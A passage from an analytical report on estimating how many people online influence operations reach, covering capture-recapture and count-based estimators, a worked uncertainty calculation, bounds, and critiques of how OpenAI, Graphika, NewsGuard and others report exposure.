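Bots that comment twice lower the estimate instead. Adding 500 of them to the original data raises f₂ to 1,100 and reduces the estimate to about 8,600, even though the comment section looks busier.

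Statisticians use one-inflated models for data with too many singletons. *singleRcapture* (2024), which describes software for this kind of analysis, credits Godwin and Böhning with introducing them in 2017, and *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture-recapture data* (2025) is a recent addition. These models add a separate probability of being seen exactly once and infer the excess from the pattern of the higher counts. They might work well for disposable bots. But they can't distinguish a bot from a person who commented once and then blocked the account, so it would still be worth checking a sample of the once-seen accounts by hand.

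Username changes cause an even larger error. If 200 of the people who commented twice changed their usernames between comments, and the analyst matched by username, each would be counted as two accounts that commented once. S would then be 4,200, f₁ would be 3,400 and f₂ would be 400, and the estimate would rise from 11,500 to 18,650.

Ecologists see the same effect when they identify animals from hair or droppings, because an error in reading the DNA adds a nonexistent animal to the records, and that animal is never caught again. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* found signs of this in a study of black bears in Michigan, and fits models that allow for misread identities. An investigator can often avoid the problem by recording a platform's permanent account number instead of the username, but these numbers don't show when one person owns two accounts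 or one operator runs fifty.

Recommendation feeds are likely to show more of the operation's posts to someone who has commented on one, which makes a second comment more likely. Ecologists call animals that return to the bait "trap-happy". Like these animals, repeat commenters raise the number of recaptures, so the estimate comes out too low.

### From people who engage to people who watch

The 11,500 figure estimates how many people would comment on posts like these, given enough posts. It excludes people who watch but never comment, who are probably most of the audience. *singleRcapture* explains that this kind of estimate covers only observable units, because the data contain no information about units with zero chance of appearing.

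To estimate the number of viewers, an analyst needs to know what share of them engage. In Meta's records, 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw the deceptive networks' posts reshared any of them. If the 4,000 accounts in the example were resharers and the same rate held, the posts would have reached 4,000 ÷ 0.057, or about 70,000 people. Dividing the 11,500 by 5.7% would overstate the audience at about 200,000, because the 5.7% counts only people who reshared, and 7,500 of the 11,500 did not.

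To estimate viewers from the 11,500, the analyst would have to divide it by the share of viewers who would ever reshare such a post, and nobody measures that share. So if the analyst has a complete list of the people who engaged, capture-recapture adds nothing to the estimate of viewers. It could help when the analyst has collected comments from only some of the posts and wants to know how many people commented across all the posts, though the estimate will include some people who commented on none.

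### Uses on online populations

The closest real application estimated the size of Twitter. In *Estimating the Size of Online Social Networks*, Ye and Wu used the public timeline, a feed in which Twitter then provided 20 recent posts every minute. They treated the accounts in one day's feed as the marked sample and the accounts in the next day's feed as the recapture. They estimated about 1.2 million users, which they interpreted as the number who actively posted each day. Twitter reportedly had 175 million users in total at the time.

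Ye and Wu also pooled the whole feed from February 2009 to November 2010, which contained 17.3 million sightings of 6.9 million different accounts. A related method gave an estimate of 7.8 million accounts in total. Outside figures suggested that nearly 40 million public accounts had posted at least once, about five times the estimate.

They give several likely reasons. The feed sampled posts rather than users, so prolific accounts appeared repeatedly, which is the conspicuous-accounts problem from the table above at a scale of millions. Twitter also drew the feed from a restricted group of users, and the site was growing quickly. All of these would also affect a study of people who comment on propaganda.

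*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) proposes that an adversary could use the Lincoln–Petersen estimator to estimate how many people visit a website on Tor, a network that hides who its users are. The adversary would recognise visitors only by the server through which they entered the network, and several people can share one server. The estimates were reasonable for small audiences but far off when the visitors made up 1% of all Tor users.

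Nielsen's patent *Methods, systems, articles of manufacture, and apparatus to estimate audience population* (Sheppard, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) describes sampling an audience repeatedly and counting how many people reappear. The method relies on identifiers such as browser cookies or device addresses, which a measurement company can collect but an outside investigator can't.

The work closest in subject is David Corliss's, described in his 2018 talk *Bayesian capture-recapture in social justice research*, on estimating the size of hate groups from hate speech on social media. A different approach to counting bots uses the links between accounts. In *Estimating the Bot Population on Twitter via Random Walk Based Sampling*, Fukuda, Nakajima and Shudo (2022) move at random from account to account along those links, allowing for private accounts and for Twitter's limit on how many of a user's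 followers it returns at once. Their method estimates the number of bots on a whole platform, so an investigator would still have to work out which ones belonged to a particular operation.

### The same sightings from different populations

Ye and Wu could compare their estimate with other figures for Twitter's size. An investigator usually has no other figures to compare with and may be unable to tell from the data that the estimate is wrong.

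Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, proved the point for marked animals whose chances of capture differ. Two reasonable models of those differences can predict practically the same observations from populations of very different sizes. A follow-up, *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004), gives an example with five sampling occasions. One model draws each animal's chance of capture from a logit-normal distribution and the other from a beta distribution, two common curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For every 100 animals that somebody has seen, they predict:

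| | Logit-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Seen twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Seen three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Seen four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Seen five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **Never seen** | **83** | **156** |

One model implies a population of 183 and the other 256, yet it would take an enormous sample to distinguish them. If 4,000 people had engaged with five posts in this pattern, the total audience could be about 7,300 or about 10,200.

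Excluding animals that are almost impossible to catch doesn't help. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Two different models then produce exactly the same data, but one implies 22 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other 15. More data of the same kind could never show which model is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the same argument about estimates from several lists.

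Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a general criterion for when the population size can be recovered, and showed that common families of models meet it. Link had already accepted that the size can be recovered within such families, so the two positions are compatible. Someone who knows that the chances of capture follow a beta distribution can estimate the total, but nobody knows this about fish, and there is even less reason to believe it about people scrolling through a feed.

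It may be more realistic to estimate only the part of the population that is easier to find. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. In the paper's simulations, this had a much lower expected error than trying to estimate everyone, even when the goal was to know the size of the whole population. An investigator could similarly report how many accounts had, for example, at least a one-in-ten chance of being found, and state that the figure leaves out the best-hidden ones.

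### Views as sightings of unmarked animals

Everything so far requires recognising individuals when they appear again. A public view counter doesn't allow that, just as a ranger's daily deer counts don't show whether Tuesday's deer are the same as Monday's.

Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, showed how to estimate the abundance of unmarked animals from repeated counts at many sites. The estimate relies on how much the counts at a site vary from one visit to the next.

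Suppose a ranger counts ten deer on an average morning. They could be 100 deer, each with a 10% chance of being in view, or 20 deer, each with a 50% chance. The variance of the counts would be 9 in the first case and 5 in the second, because for this kind of counting:

**variance ÷ mean = 1 − chance of being seen**

The ranger can therefore use the variance to work out the chance of seeing a deer, then divide the mean by that chance to get the number of deer.

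This estimate is very sensitive to the measured variance. If the variance is 9.5 instead of 9, the estimate doubles from 100 deer to 200, and if it is 10 or more, no finite number of deer fits. Suppose there are really 20 deer, and each has a 40% chance of being in view on misty mornings and a 60% chance on clear ones. If half the mornings are misty, the variance is 8.8, compared with 5 if the chance were always 50%, and the ranger will estimate 83 deer.

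Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, tested the effects of this kind of variation, changes in the population over time, and counting some animals twice. Departures from the assumptions that were too small for the usual tests of fit to detect led to large errors.

View counts badly violate these assumptions. Most platforms routinely count the same viewer more than once. If every deer in the example were counted three times, the mean would be 30 and the variance at least 45, and the method could not produce an estimate. The chance that a follower sees a post also changes from day to day with the feed's ranking and the news.

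Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, argue that counts of unmarked animals lack critical information. Without it, plausible models with quite different populations, or with no definite population at all, can produce data that look the same in practice. They conclude that typical count data can be used reliably only to estimate relative abundance, such as whether there are more deer this year than last. They advise anyone who needs an absolute number to collect other data on how likely an animal is to be detected.

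Donated viewing histories could supply such data for online audiences, because a donor who watched two of an operation's videos is a recapture. Without these histories, view counts over time can at best show a trend. If a channel's daily views double between May and June while the counting rule and the share of bots stay the same, its exposure has doubled, but the number of people it reaches may not have.

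## A worked estimate from raw views to a range of people

In this hypothetical example, an operation posts AI-made news clips aimed at a country with 40 million adults. On December 1, 2026, an analyst checks the view counters on every known post and finds 6 million views on X, 4 million on TikTok and 2 million on YouTube, all on videos posted after the August rule change. The total of 12 million combines three different definitions of a view. That is tolerable here only because the analyst knows so little about each platform that the same wide corrections apply to all three.

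For each correction, the analyst writes down a 90% range, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

- The human share of the views is 0.4 to 0.8. The counts rose smoothly and the posts drew ordinary numbers of likes, unlike Matryoshka's, but platforms leave much bought engagement in place for weeks.
- The share of those human views that come from the target country is 0.3 to 0.7. The clips are in its language and about its politics, though automatic dubbing and emigrants add viewers elsewhere.
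- Each person reached on a platform watched 2 to 20 times there. Most networks in Meta's Facebook records averaged 1.2 to 5.9 views per user, and the big meme network on Instagram averaged 24.
- Removing people counted on more than one platform leaves 0.8 to 1.0 of the summed audiences. Direct evidence is thin, but on Facebook the audiences of deceptive networks overlapped far more than chance would suggest.
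- Undetected posts and untracked reshares multiply the audience by 1 to 3. Capture-recapture gives a rough idea of how many accounts are missing, and reshares made Rally Forge's audience more than ten times as large as its direct one, so 3 is no ceiling.

Writing the last two corrections as multipliers puts the whole chain into one line:

**people = views × human share × target share ÷ views per person × overlap × multiplier**

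### Finding the middle

Because the corrections multiply, the middle of a range should be the number that is as many times larger than the low end as it is smaller than the high end. For 2 to 20 that is 6.3, which is 3.2 times 2, while 20 is 3.2 times 6.3. To find it, multiply the two ends and take the square root. The ordinary halfway point, 11, is 5.5 times the low end, but the high end is only 1.8 times 11. Using the five middles gives:

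**12 million × 0.566 × 0.458 ÷ 6.32 × 0.894 × 1.73 = 0.76 million people**

An analyst who used 11 views per person would have got 0.44 million from the same evidence.

### Finding the width

The simplest way to get a range is to set every factor to the end that gives the fewest people, then to the end that gives the most. This gives 58,000 to 10.1 million people. If the five factors are unrelated, that is too wide for a 90% range, because all five would have to be extreme in the same direction. More often, errors in different factors partly cancel.

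When errors are unrelated, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. For factors that multiply, this rule applies to errors measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. On that scale, a doubling is the same distance whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20.

It also requires a shape for each range. The usual choice is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, called a log-normal distribution, which makes values near the middle likelier than values near the ends. Statisticians measure the width of a bell curve by its standard deviation, and 90% of the curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle on either side. A 90% range is therefore 3.29 standard deviations wide, and each factor's spread is:

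**spread = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

| Factor | 90% range | Middle | ln(high ÷ low) | Spread | Spread squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.4–0.8 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 6% |
| Target share | 0.3–0.7 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.066 | 9% |
| Views per person | 2–20 | 6.3 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.490 | 68% |
| Overlap | 0.8–1.0 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Undetected posts and reshares | 1–3 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.112 | 16% |
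| **All five** | | | | **0.85** | **0.717** | **100%** |

The squares add up to 0.717, whose square root is 0.85. To convert this to a range of people, we multiply 0.85 by 1.645, which gives 1.39, and raise e to that power, which gives 4.0. The upper end of the range is the middle estimate multiplied by 4.0, and the lower end is the middle estimate divided by 4.0. The operation therefore reached between 0.19 million and 3.1 million people, or 0.5% to 8% of the country's adults.

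*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (Braband and Schäbe, 2015) uses the same rule for safety calculations on railways and other systems. Its rule of thumb is that uncertainty grows by about 50% with the first multiplication and by about another 30% with each one after that. Here the combined spread is only 21% larger than that of views per person alone, because the other factors are much less uncertain.

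About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many times each person watched. To decide what to measure next, *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (Johnston, Rickett and Jones, 2014) suggests shrinking each input's spread by 10% and seeing how much the answer tightens. Doing this for views per person reduces the final spread by 6.7%, compared with 0.6% for the human share. Even if the analyst learned the exact human share, the range would only narrow to 0.20–2.9 million, so months of work on detecting bots would hardly change the result, provided the assumed range of 0.4 to 0.8 for that share is right.

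The records from Appel and colleagues offer a check on the range of 2 to 20 views per person. The median Facebook network had 2.8 views per user, well below the assumed middle, and at that frequency the operation would have reached 1.7 million people. At the Instagram meme network's 24 views per user, it would have reached 0.2 million. Both figures fall inside the estimated range of people reached, but if the operation resembles an ordinary Facebook network, the middle estimate of 0.76 million is less than half the actual number.

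### If platforms disclose unique accounts

Now let the three platforms report how many different accounts saw the known posts, and let the numbers add up to 2 million worldwide. Views per person drops out of the formula:

**2 million × 0.566 × 0.458 × 0.894 × 1.73 = 0.80 million people**

The central estimate barely changes, but the range narrows to 0.37–1.8 million, so the top is now about 5 times the bottom instead of 16 times. This assumes that the human and target-country shares are the same for accounts as for views, which would not hold if bots watch repeatedly. If the platforms also disclose that 900,000 of the accounts are in the target country, the estimate becomes 0.79 million, with a range of 0.41–1.5 million. About 70% of the remaining uncertainty then comes from undetected posts and reshares, so the analyst's time is better spent looking for missing accounts.

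If only TikTok reports how many accounts saw the posts, and its 4 million views came from 800,000 accounts, the other 8 million views could still have come from anywhere between 400,000 and 4 million accounts. The total is then 1.2–4.8 million accounts instead of 0.6–6 million. The final range narrows from 16-fold to roughly 8-fold, although TikTok had only a third of the views.

### If most of the views are bots

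The smooth growth curve may have misled the analyst, since carefully paced orders of fake views also produce one. If the true human share is between 0.01 and 0.05, the same arithmetic gives about 30,000 people, with a range of 6,000 to 145,000. The original 90% range of 0.19–3.1 million lies entirely above that, yet the table would still have shown the human share as a minor source of uncertainty. The percentages in its last column are calculated from the ranges the analyst entered, so a reader can't tell from them whether one of those ranges is wrong.

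Disclosure of unique accounts wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because a supplier who uses 2 million bot accounts produces 2 million unique accounts.

An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this could blend the two cases into one range of about 16,000 to 2.8 million. That range reflects the analyst's uncertainty, but it is not very helpful because it covers two quite different situations, a campaign with a real audience and one with almost none. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model* (2022), a paper on combining medical studies, recommends keeping doubts about the corrections separate from other uncertainty by working with a set of possible corrections. For the operation, that means publishing both estimates and saying what evidence would decide between them.

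### Factors that move together

Adding the squares is right only if the errors are unrelated, and some of these clearly aren't. Bots lower the human share and also raise apparent frequency. In the earlier example of a post seen by 100 bots and 900 people, 26% of the 6,800 views were human. An analyst who divides all the views by all 1,000 accounts gets 6.8 views per account. Applying both corrections then gives 6,800 × 0.26 ÷ 6.8 = 260 people instead of 900, because the calculation corrects for the bots twice.

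Even a careful analyst may overestimate frequency where bots are most numerous. Correlation measures such links on a scale from −1 to 1. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors in human share and frequency, the range widens from 0.19–3.1 million to 0.17–3.5 million. Reshares create another link because the people they reach usually see fewer posts each, so a high multiplier tends to come with a low frequency. If that correlation is also −0.5, the range becomes 0.14–4.3 million. If all five errors always pushed the estimate in the same direction, the range would be the full 58,000 to 10.1 million.

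The two shares can also be related. Suppose 60% of the views are human and a platform reports that 50% of *all* views come from the target country. Multiplying the shares gives 30%, or 3.6 million human views from that country. The true figure is 6 million if every bot connects from abroad and 1.2 million if every bot poses as a local. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (2026) warns that correcting biases one at a time can mislead in this way because it treats each bias as if it acted alone.

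Simulation handles these links better than adding squares does. The computer draws a random value for each factor, with related factors varying together, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the range. Compilers of national greenhouse-gas inventories face the same choice, and according to course material from the GHG Institute, simple error propagation ignores such dependencies.

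### Skewed ranges

The bell curve on the logarithmic scale allows some impossible values. One time in twenty it gives a multiplier below 1, and one time in twenty it gives an overlap factor above 1, which would mean that removing duplicates increased the number of people. Neither changes the estimate much here, and a simulation can exclude them.

The estimate of 0.76 million people is a median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The average of the possible values is higher, about 1.1 million, because the range stretches much further upwards than downwards. Anyone estimating the total audience of ten operations should add the averages, because adding the medians would give too low a total.

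*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which concerns the apparent absence of alien civilisations, gives a more extreme example. If each of nine probabilities has a best guess of 0.1, their product is one in a billion. If each is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the average product is still one in a billion, but half of the time the product is below about one in 11 billion. The gap between the typical answer and the average grows with the number of uncertain factors.

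Dividing by an uncertain number also skews the result. Johnston and colleagues calculated how long a protein takes to drift across a bacterium, which means dividing by a measured diffusion rate of 7.7 ± 2.5. The answer had a standard deviation 2.4 times its average, because the few very low values of the rate gave very long times. An estimate of people reached likewise divides by views per person. If the analyst lowers the bottom of the range for views per person from 2 to 1, the upper end of the estimate rises substantially, and a value near 1 is quite plausible for one-off viral posts.

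### Ranges that are guesses

The analyst can't get any of the five ranges from the view count. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (2025) makes the general point that the size of a measurement error can't be worked out from the mismeasured data alone, so the correction has to come from another source, usually a study that compared the faulty measure with a good one. Very few such studies exist for influence operations, so the analyst fills the gaps with judgement.

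People are bad at setting ranges like these. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than novices' ranges but were also narrower, so they missed about as often. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (2021), 93 experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes of the Covid-19 pandemic. On average, 1.8 of the four outcomes fell inside an expert's ranges, when three should have. For laypeople, the average was 0.5.

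If the analyst is that overconfident and every stated 90% range is really a 50% range, the combined range of 0.19–3.1 million is also a 50% range. A true 90% range would then run from about 26,000 to 23 million people, with an upper end nearly twice the number of views.

Asking better questions can reduce overconfidence. An abstract quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* describes asking experts for a realistic low, a realistic high and a best guess, and then how confident they are that the true value lies between the low and the high. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time still did so 68.1% of the time. Correcting for that much overconfidence means widening each range by 29% on the logarithmic scale, which turns 0.19–3.1 million into 0.13–4.6 million. This correction seems a reasonable default for an analyst who has no record of past estimates to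 check against.

### Ranges against hard bounds

Some researchers would refuse to do the calculation at all, since it depends on guesses about distributions that nobody can check. They would report only the limits that the data and a few well-supported assumptions imply, an approach that economists call partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives its guiding principle as a "law of decreasing credibility": stronger assumptions give sharper answers that deserve less belief. The operation shows the trade:

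| What the analyst assumes | People reached |
|---|---|
| Only that the country has 40 million adults | 0 to 40 million |
| Every factor lies somewhere in its range | 58,000 to 10.1 million |
| The factors also vary independently, with bell curves on the logarithmic scale | 0.19 to 3.1 million, nine times in ten |
| Every factor equals its middle value | 0.76 million |

The lowest row is the easiest to quote and the hardest to defend.

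Bounds can account for missing location data. Suppose a platform knows the country of 60% of the human viewers, and 60% of those are in the target country. Known local viewers are then 36% of the audience. The 40% whose country is unknown could all be abroad or all be local, so the target share is between 36% and 76%. An estimate of 60%, which many analysts would give, assumes that the unknown viewers are like the known ones. That may be right, but people who hide their location could easily differ from those who don't.

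The range of 58,000 to 10.1 million is narrow enough to reject a headline that 12 million people in the country saw the clips. A range of 0 to 40 million is too wide to be useful, which is a common complaint about bounds. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case method for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but thought the same of its results by 1977.

Combining bounds from different sources also narrows the range. If a platform's records show that at least 300,000 people in the country saw the clips, and a good random panel shows that no more than 2 million did, the true number lies between the two. This estimate doesn't require guessing the average number of views per person.

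The Covid-19 pandemic lets us compare the two approaches on one problem. In April 2020, American authorities had counts of positive tests that missed most infections, much as an investigator has counts that miss some posts. In *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, Wu, Mertens and colleagues (2020) corrected the 721,245 confirmed cases using 10,000 random draws from assumed ranges for the uncertain factors. They estimated 6.5 million infections, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 14.9 million, and attributed roughly 85% of the gap to untested people and the rest to inaccurate tests. They also tried other assumptions, including a link between two of the factors, but only a higher infection rate among untested people with few or no symptoms changed the estimate much. That rate was the quantity with the least evidence.

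Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated bounds for almost the same date. Assuming that untested people were no likelier to be infected than tested ones, they concluded that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected, and between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York. Wu and colleagues' estimates for individual states ranged from about 0.3% to 6.5%. Antibody surveys from around that time, some of which used poor tests, found 0.4% to 4.4% in several places, so Wu and colleagues' estimates seem to have been about the right size and the bounds far too wide for planning. Manski and Molinari could still use bounds to show that the death rate among all infected people in Italy was at most 8.6%, compared with 12.5% among confirmed cases.

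Their assumption about untested people suggests a similar one for undetected accounts, that they are no more popular on average than the known ones, because large audiences make accounts easier to find. In the earlier case, two teams found 580 accounts and estimated that 420 were missing. If the known accounts reached 500,000 different people and averaged 1,000 viewers each, the missing ones added at most 420,000 people under this assumption, so the multiplier is between 1 and 1.84. This range excludes untracked reshares and relies on the estimate of 420, but it is easier to defend than "1 to 3".

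*Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of a statistical method, fairly objects that researchers who report only bounds can leave out what they know. Two datasets may give identical bounds even when only one contains good evidence of an effect. Similarly, two operations could share the limits of 58,000 and 10.1 million when one analyst has seen nine similar campaigns with a frequency near 3 and the other has seen none. The review suggests reporting estimates alongside bounds, which seems right for influence operations and adds only one line.

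### The minimum to publish

Greenhouse-gas inventories show that routine reporting of this kind is feasible. Slides from UNFCCC (2025), the UN's climate body, describe a 95% interval for each category of emissions and for the national total, along with each input's contribution to the overall uncertainty. A published estimate of an operation's audience needs five things:

- The raw count for each platform, with the date of the reading.
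- The unit, both of the raw count (post views, video starts, advert reach) and of the estimate (accounts or people, in which country, over what period).
- Each correction, with its range and whether the range comes from a measurement, a comparable case or a guess.
- The resulting range, with the assumption about independence and, ideally, the outer limits that don't need it.
- The largest source of uncertainty, and any single assumption that could overturn the result.

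For the invented operation, a one-paragraph statement that meets this standard might read: "On December 1, 2026, the known posts showed 6 million post views on X, 4 million video starts on TikTok and 2 million first-frame views on YouTube. After corrections for bots, foreign viewers, repeat viewing, overlap between platforms and undetected posts, set out below, the campaign probably reached between 0.2 and 3 million adults in the country, with a central estimate of 0.8 million. The range assumes the errors in the corrections are unrelated. Without that assumption, it is 0.06 to 10 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how often each person watched, which the platforms could resolve. If nearly all the views were bought, the figure would be closer to 30,000."

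## How threat assessments use exposure figures

Few published threat assessments estimate how many people an operation reached, let alone give a range. Most rate an operation by how far its material spread, quote a platform's view count, or count how much the operators produced. These methods can rank the same operations very differently.

### The Breakout Scale

Analysts often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which routinely uses the scale in its reports. Analysts check whether the material has spread to other platforms and whether it has left the community where the operators posted it, such as a circle of pro-Kremlin accounts that mostly talk to one another.

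| Category | What has happened | An operation that OpenAI put there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays on one platform and in one community | Chinese accounts on X posting about data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without leaving its community, or spreads between communities on one platform | Social media comments by an Iranian operation |
| 3 | It spreads between communities on several platforms | A content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network |
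| 4 | Mainstream media outside the social platforms carry it | Articles in African news outlets under the name of an invented academic |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | The Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | — |

The scale leaves out raw engagement because researchers need to compare operations soon after finding them, using evidence that others can check. They can see that a newspaper has repeated a claim long before anyone knows how many people read the article. Operators can also buy views, and platforms count views differently. An operation generally needs outsiders to spread its content into a new community, and they are harder to buy in bulk.

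Meta's records from 2020 give this approach some support, because most of Rally Forge's audience came from reshares by outsiders. But the Pakistani network reached over 2 million Americans with hardly any reshares, and investigators who found it only on Facebook might have put it in Category 1.

### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains a useful natural experiment. Someone linked to Rybar used a single ChatGPT prompt to write seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

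OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right, since all the posts came from the same prompt. The bigger account had about 725 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else probably helped, perhaps X's ranking of posts or bought views. OpenAI took the view counts from X and did not adjust them for bots or repeat viewing.

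OpenAI rated the Rybar operation at the top of Category 3 because its posts spread widely but no mainstream outlet picked them up. The same report rated two other operations slightly higher, at low Category 4, though they had hardly any audience on social media. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, through Facebook pages whose typical posts got fewer than ten reactions. The other published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not seem to exist. Both got their articles into news outlets, which is enough for Category 4 regardless of how many people read them.

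Operators can sometimes pay for media placements, as they can for views. OpenAI rated a Chinese operation that planted long articles in Latin American media Category 4, while acknowledging that the operators may have paid for some of the placements and that it could not measure engagement. Ratings can also rest on bad evidence. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisited a Russian operation that had received a Category 3 rating based on partnerships that later looked fictional. The operation's newer videos had between 87 and 63,300 views.

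OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) put two Chinese campaigns in Category 1. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI argued that the campaigns still mattered because they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. That may be true, but OpenAI was a target and has a commercial interest in data centres, so readers have some reason to discount its view of how much campaigns with so little engagement matter.

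The October report on "false front" operations rates a Russian operation in Latin America at Category 5, the highest rating OpenAI has given. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake email from the education authorities telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The email had no view count, and only a few school employees may have read it.

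The Iranian operation in the same report got a Category 4 for its articles and a Category 2 for its comments. Antoniuk reported that it placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Most of those followers probably never saw the Iranian articles. NPR found some of the articles in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where users post without staff review.

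OpenAI also reports that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but if "further" means a higher category, it is partly circular, because operations are rated Category 4 for getting into the media.

### Graphika's test of visible engagement

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, relies on likes, comments and shares rather than view counts. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine AI-enabled operations for the company and concluded that the operations still had limited ability to reach real audiences. They often found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarked profile pictures.

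One of Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's cases was Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and comments on others probably came from fake accounts. The researchers therefore judged that the network had failed to win organic engagement, despite the view count.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's assessment uses the evidence better than quoting 120 million views as an audience would, because it takes bots into account. But it shows limited engagement, not limited reach. Someone who lets a narrated video play while cooking dinner leaves no comment, and such people could account for millions of the views. The assessment doesn't estimate how many different people watched, and engagement data could not have provided that number.

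They also note that they disagree with the French government about CopyCop, a Russian operation that runs hundreds of fake news sites. They say its posts got minimal engagement, while VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, considered its visibility very high. They cite a report on Storm-1516, a Russian network whose activity overlaps with CopyCop's, for VIGINUM's view, so part of the disagreement may come from where each side drew the operation's boundary. Counting every influencer who repeated the stories gives a much larger audience than counting only the fake sites and their accounts.

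The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, mostly counts activity. Its 2025 threat report covered 505 incidents of foreign manipulation and about 38,000 channels. These counts help show who is active and where, but they give each incident equal weight, however many people saw it.

### Hundreds of millions of views for Storm-1516

The largest recent exposure figures concern Storm-1516, which fabricates news reports and witness videos and spreads them mainly on X. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) wrote *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They counted 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026. The claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and got 274 million views on X alone.

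The article's subheading counts these views as people, describing 30 false claims "reaching hundreds of millions of viewers". Those claims, all from 2025, had 244 million views. If at least 200 million different people had seen them, each would have viewed them at most 1.2 times on average over the year, and bots could have produced no more than 44 million of the views. France and Germany together have only about 150 million inhabitants.

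Repeat viewing must have been common, because each claim appeared in so many posts. One story, based on forged emails linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, spread through 38,000 X posts with 20.4 million views, or about 540 per post. A user who followed several of the accounts involved would have seen the story several times. Huet and colleagues describe bot accounts as part of the network's method, but don't say that they removed bot views. An advantage of their total over a count of the operation's own posts is that it seems to include posts by outsiders who passed the claims on.

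Huet and colleagues also report that Storm-1516's claims drew 97 million views in the first half of 2025 and 147 million in the second. The number of claims rose from 12 to 18, so the average stayed at about 8 million views per claim. An assessment that gave only the total views would make the network look as if it were getting better at finding an audience, when it was only publishing more claims.

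According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Bloomberg identified more than 190 stories the network had fabricated since August 2023. The X account that published the most of them had over 630,000 followers. Meduza's summary gives no total view count, but it reports that, while explaining his opposition to further support for Ukraine, then-senator JD Vance repeated a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with $75 million of stolen aid. Vance's repetition of the claim is enough for Category 5, even if hardly anyone had seen the original post.

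The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft's threat analysts found more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first quarter of 2026. It adds that over 40% of the narratives in them aimed to undermine support for Ukraine and about a third concerned elections. Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's stories, so one of the two articles may have applied them to the wrong material. Microsoft's figure counts videos, so it doesn't show how many people watched them.

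| Report | Main units | Bots | Repeat views and overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
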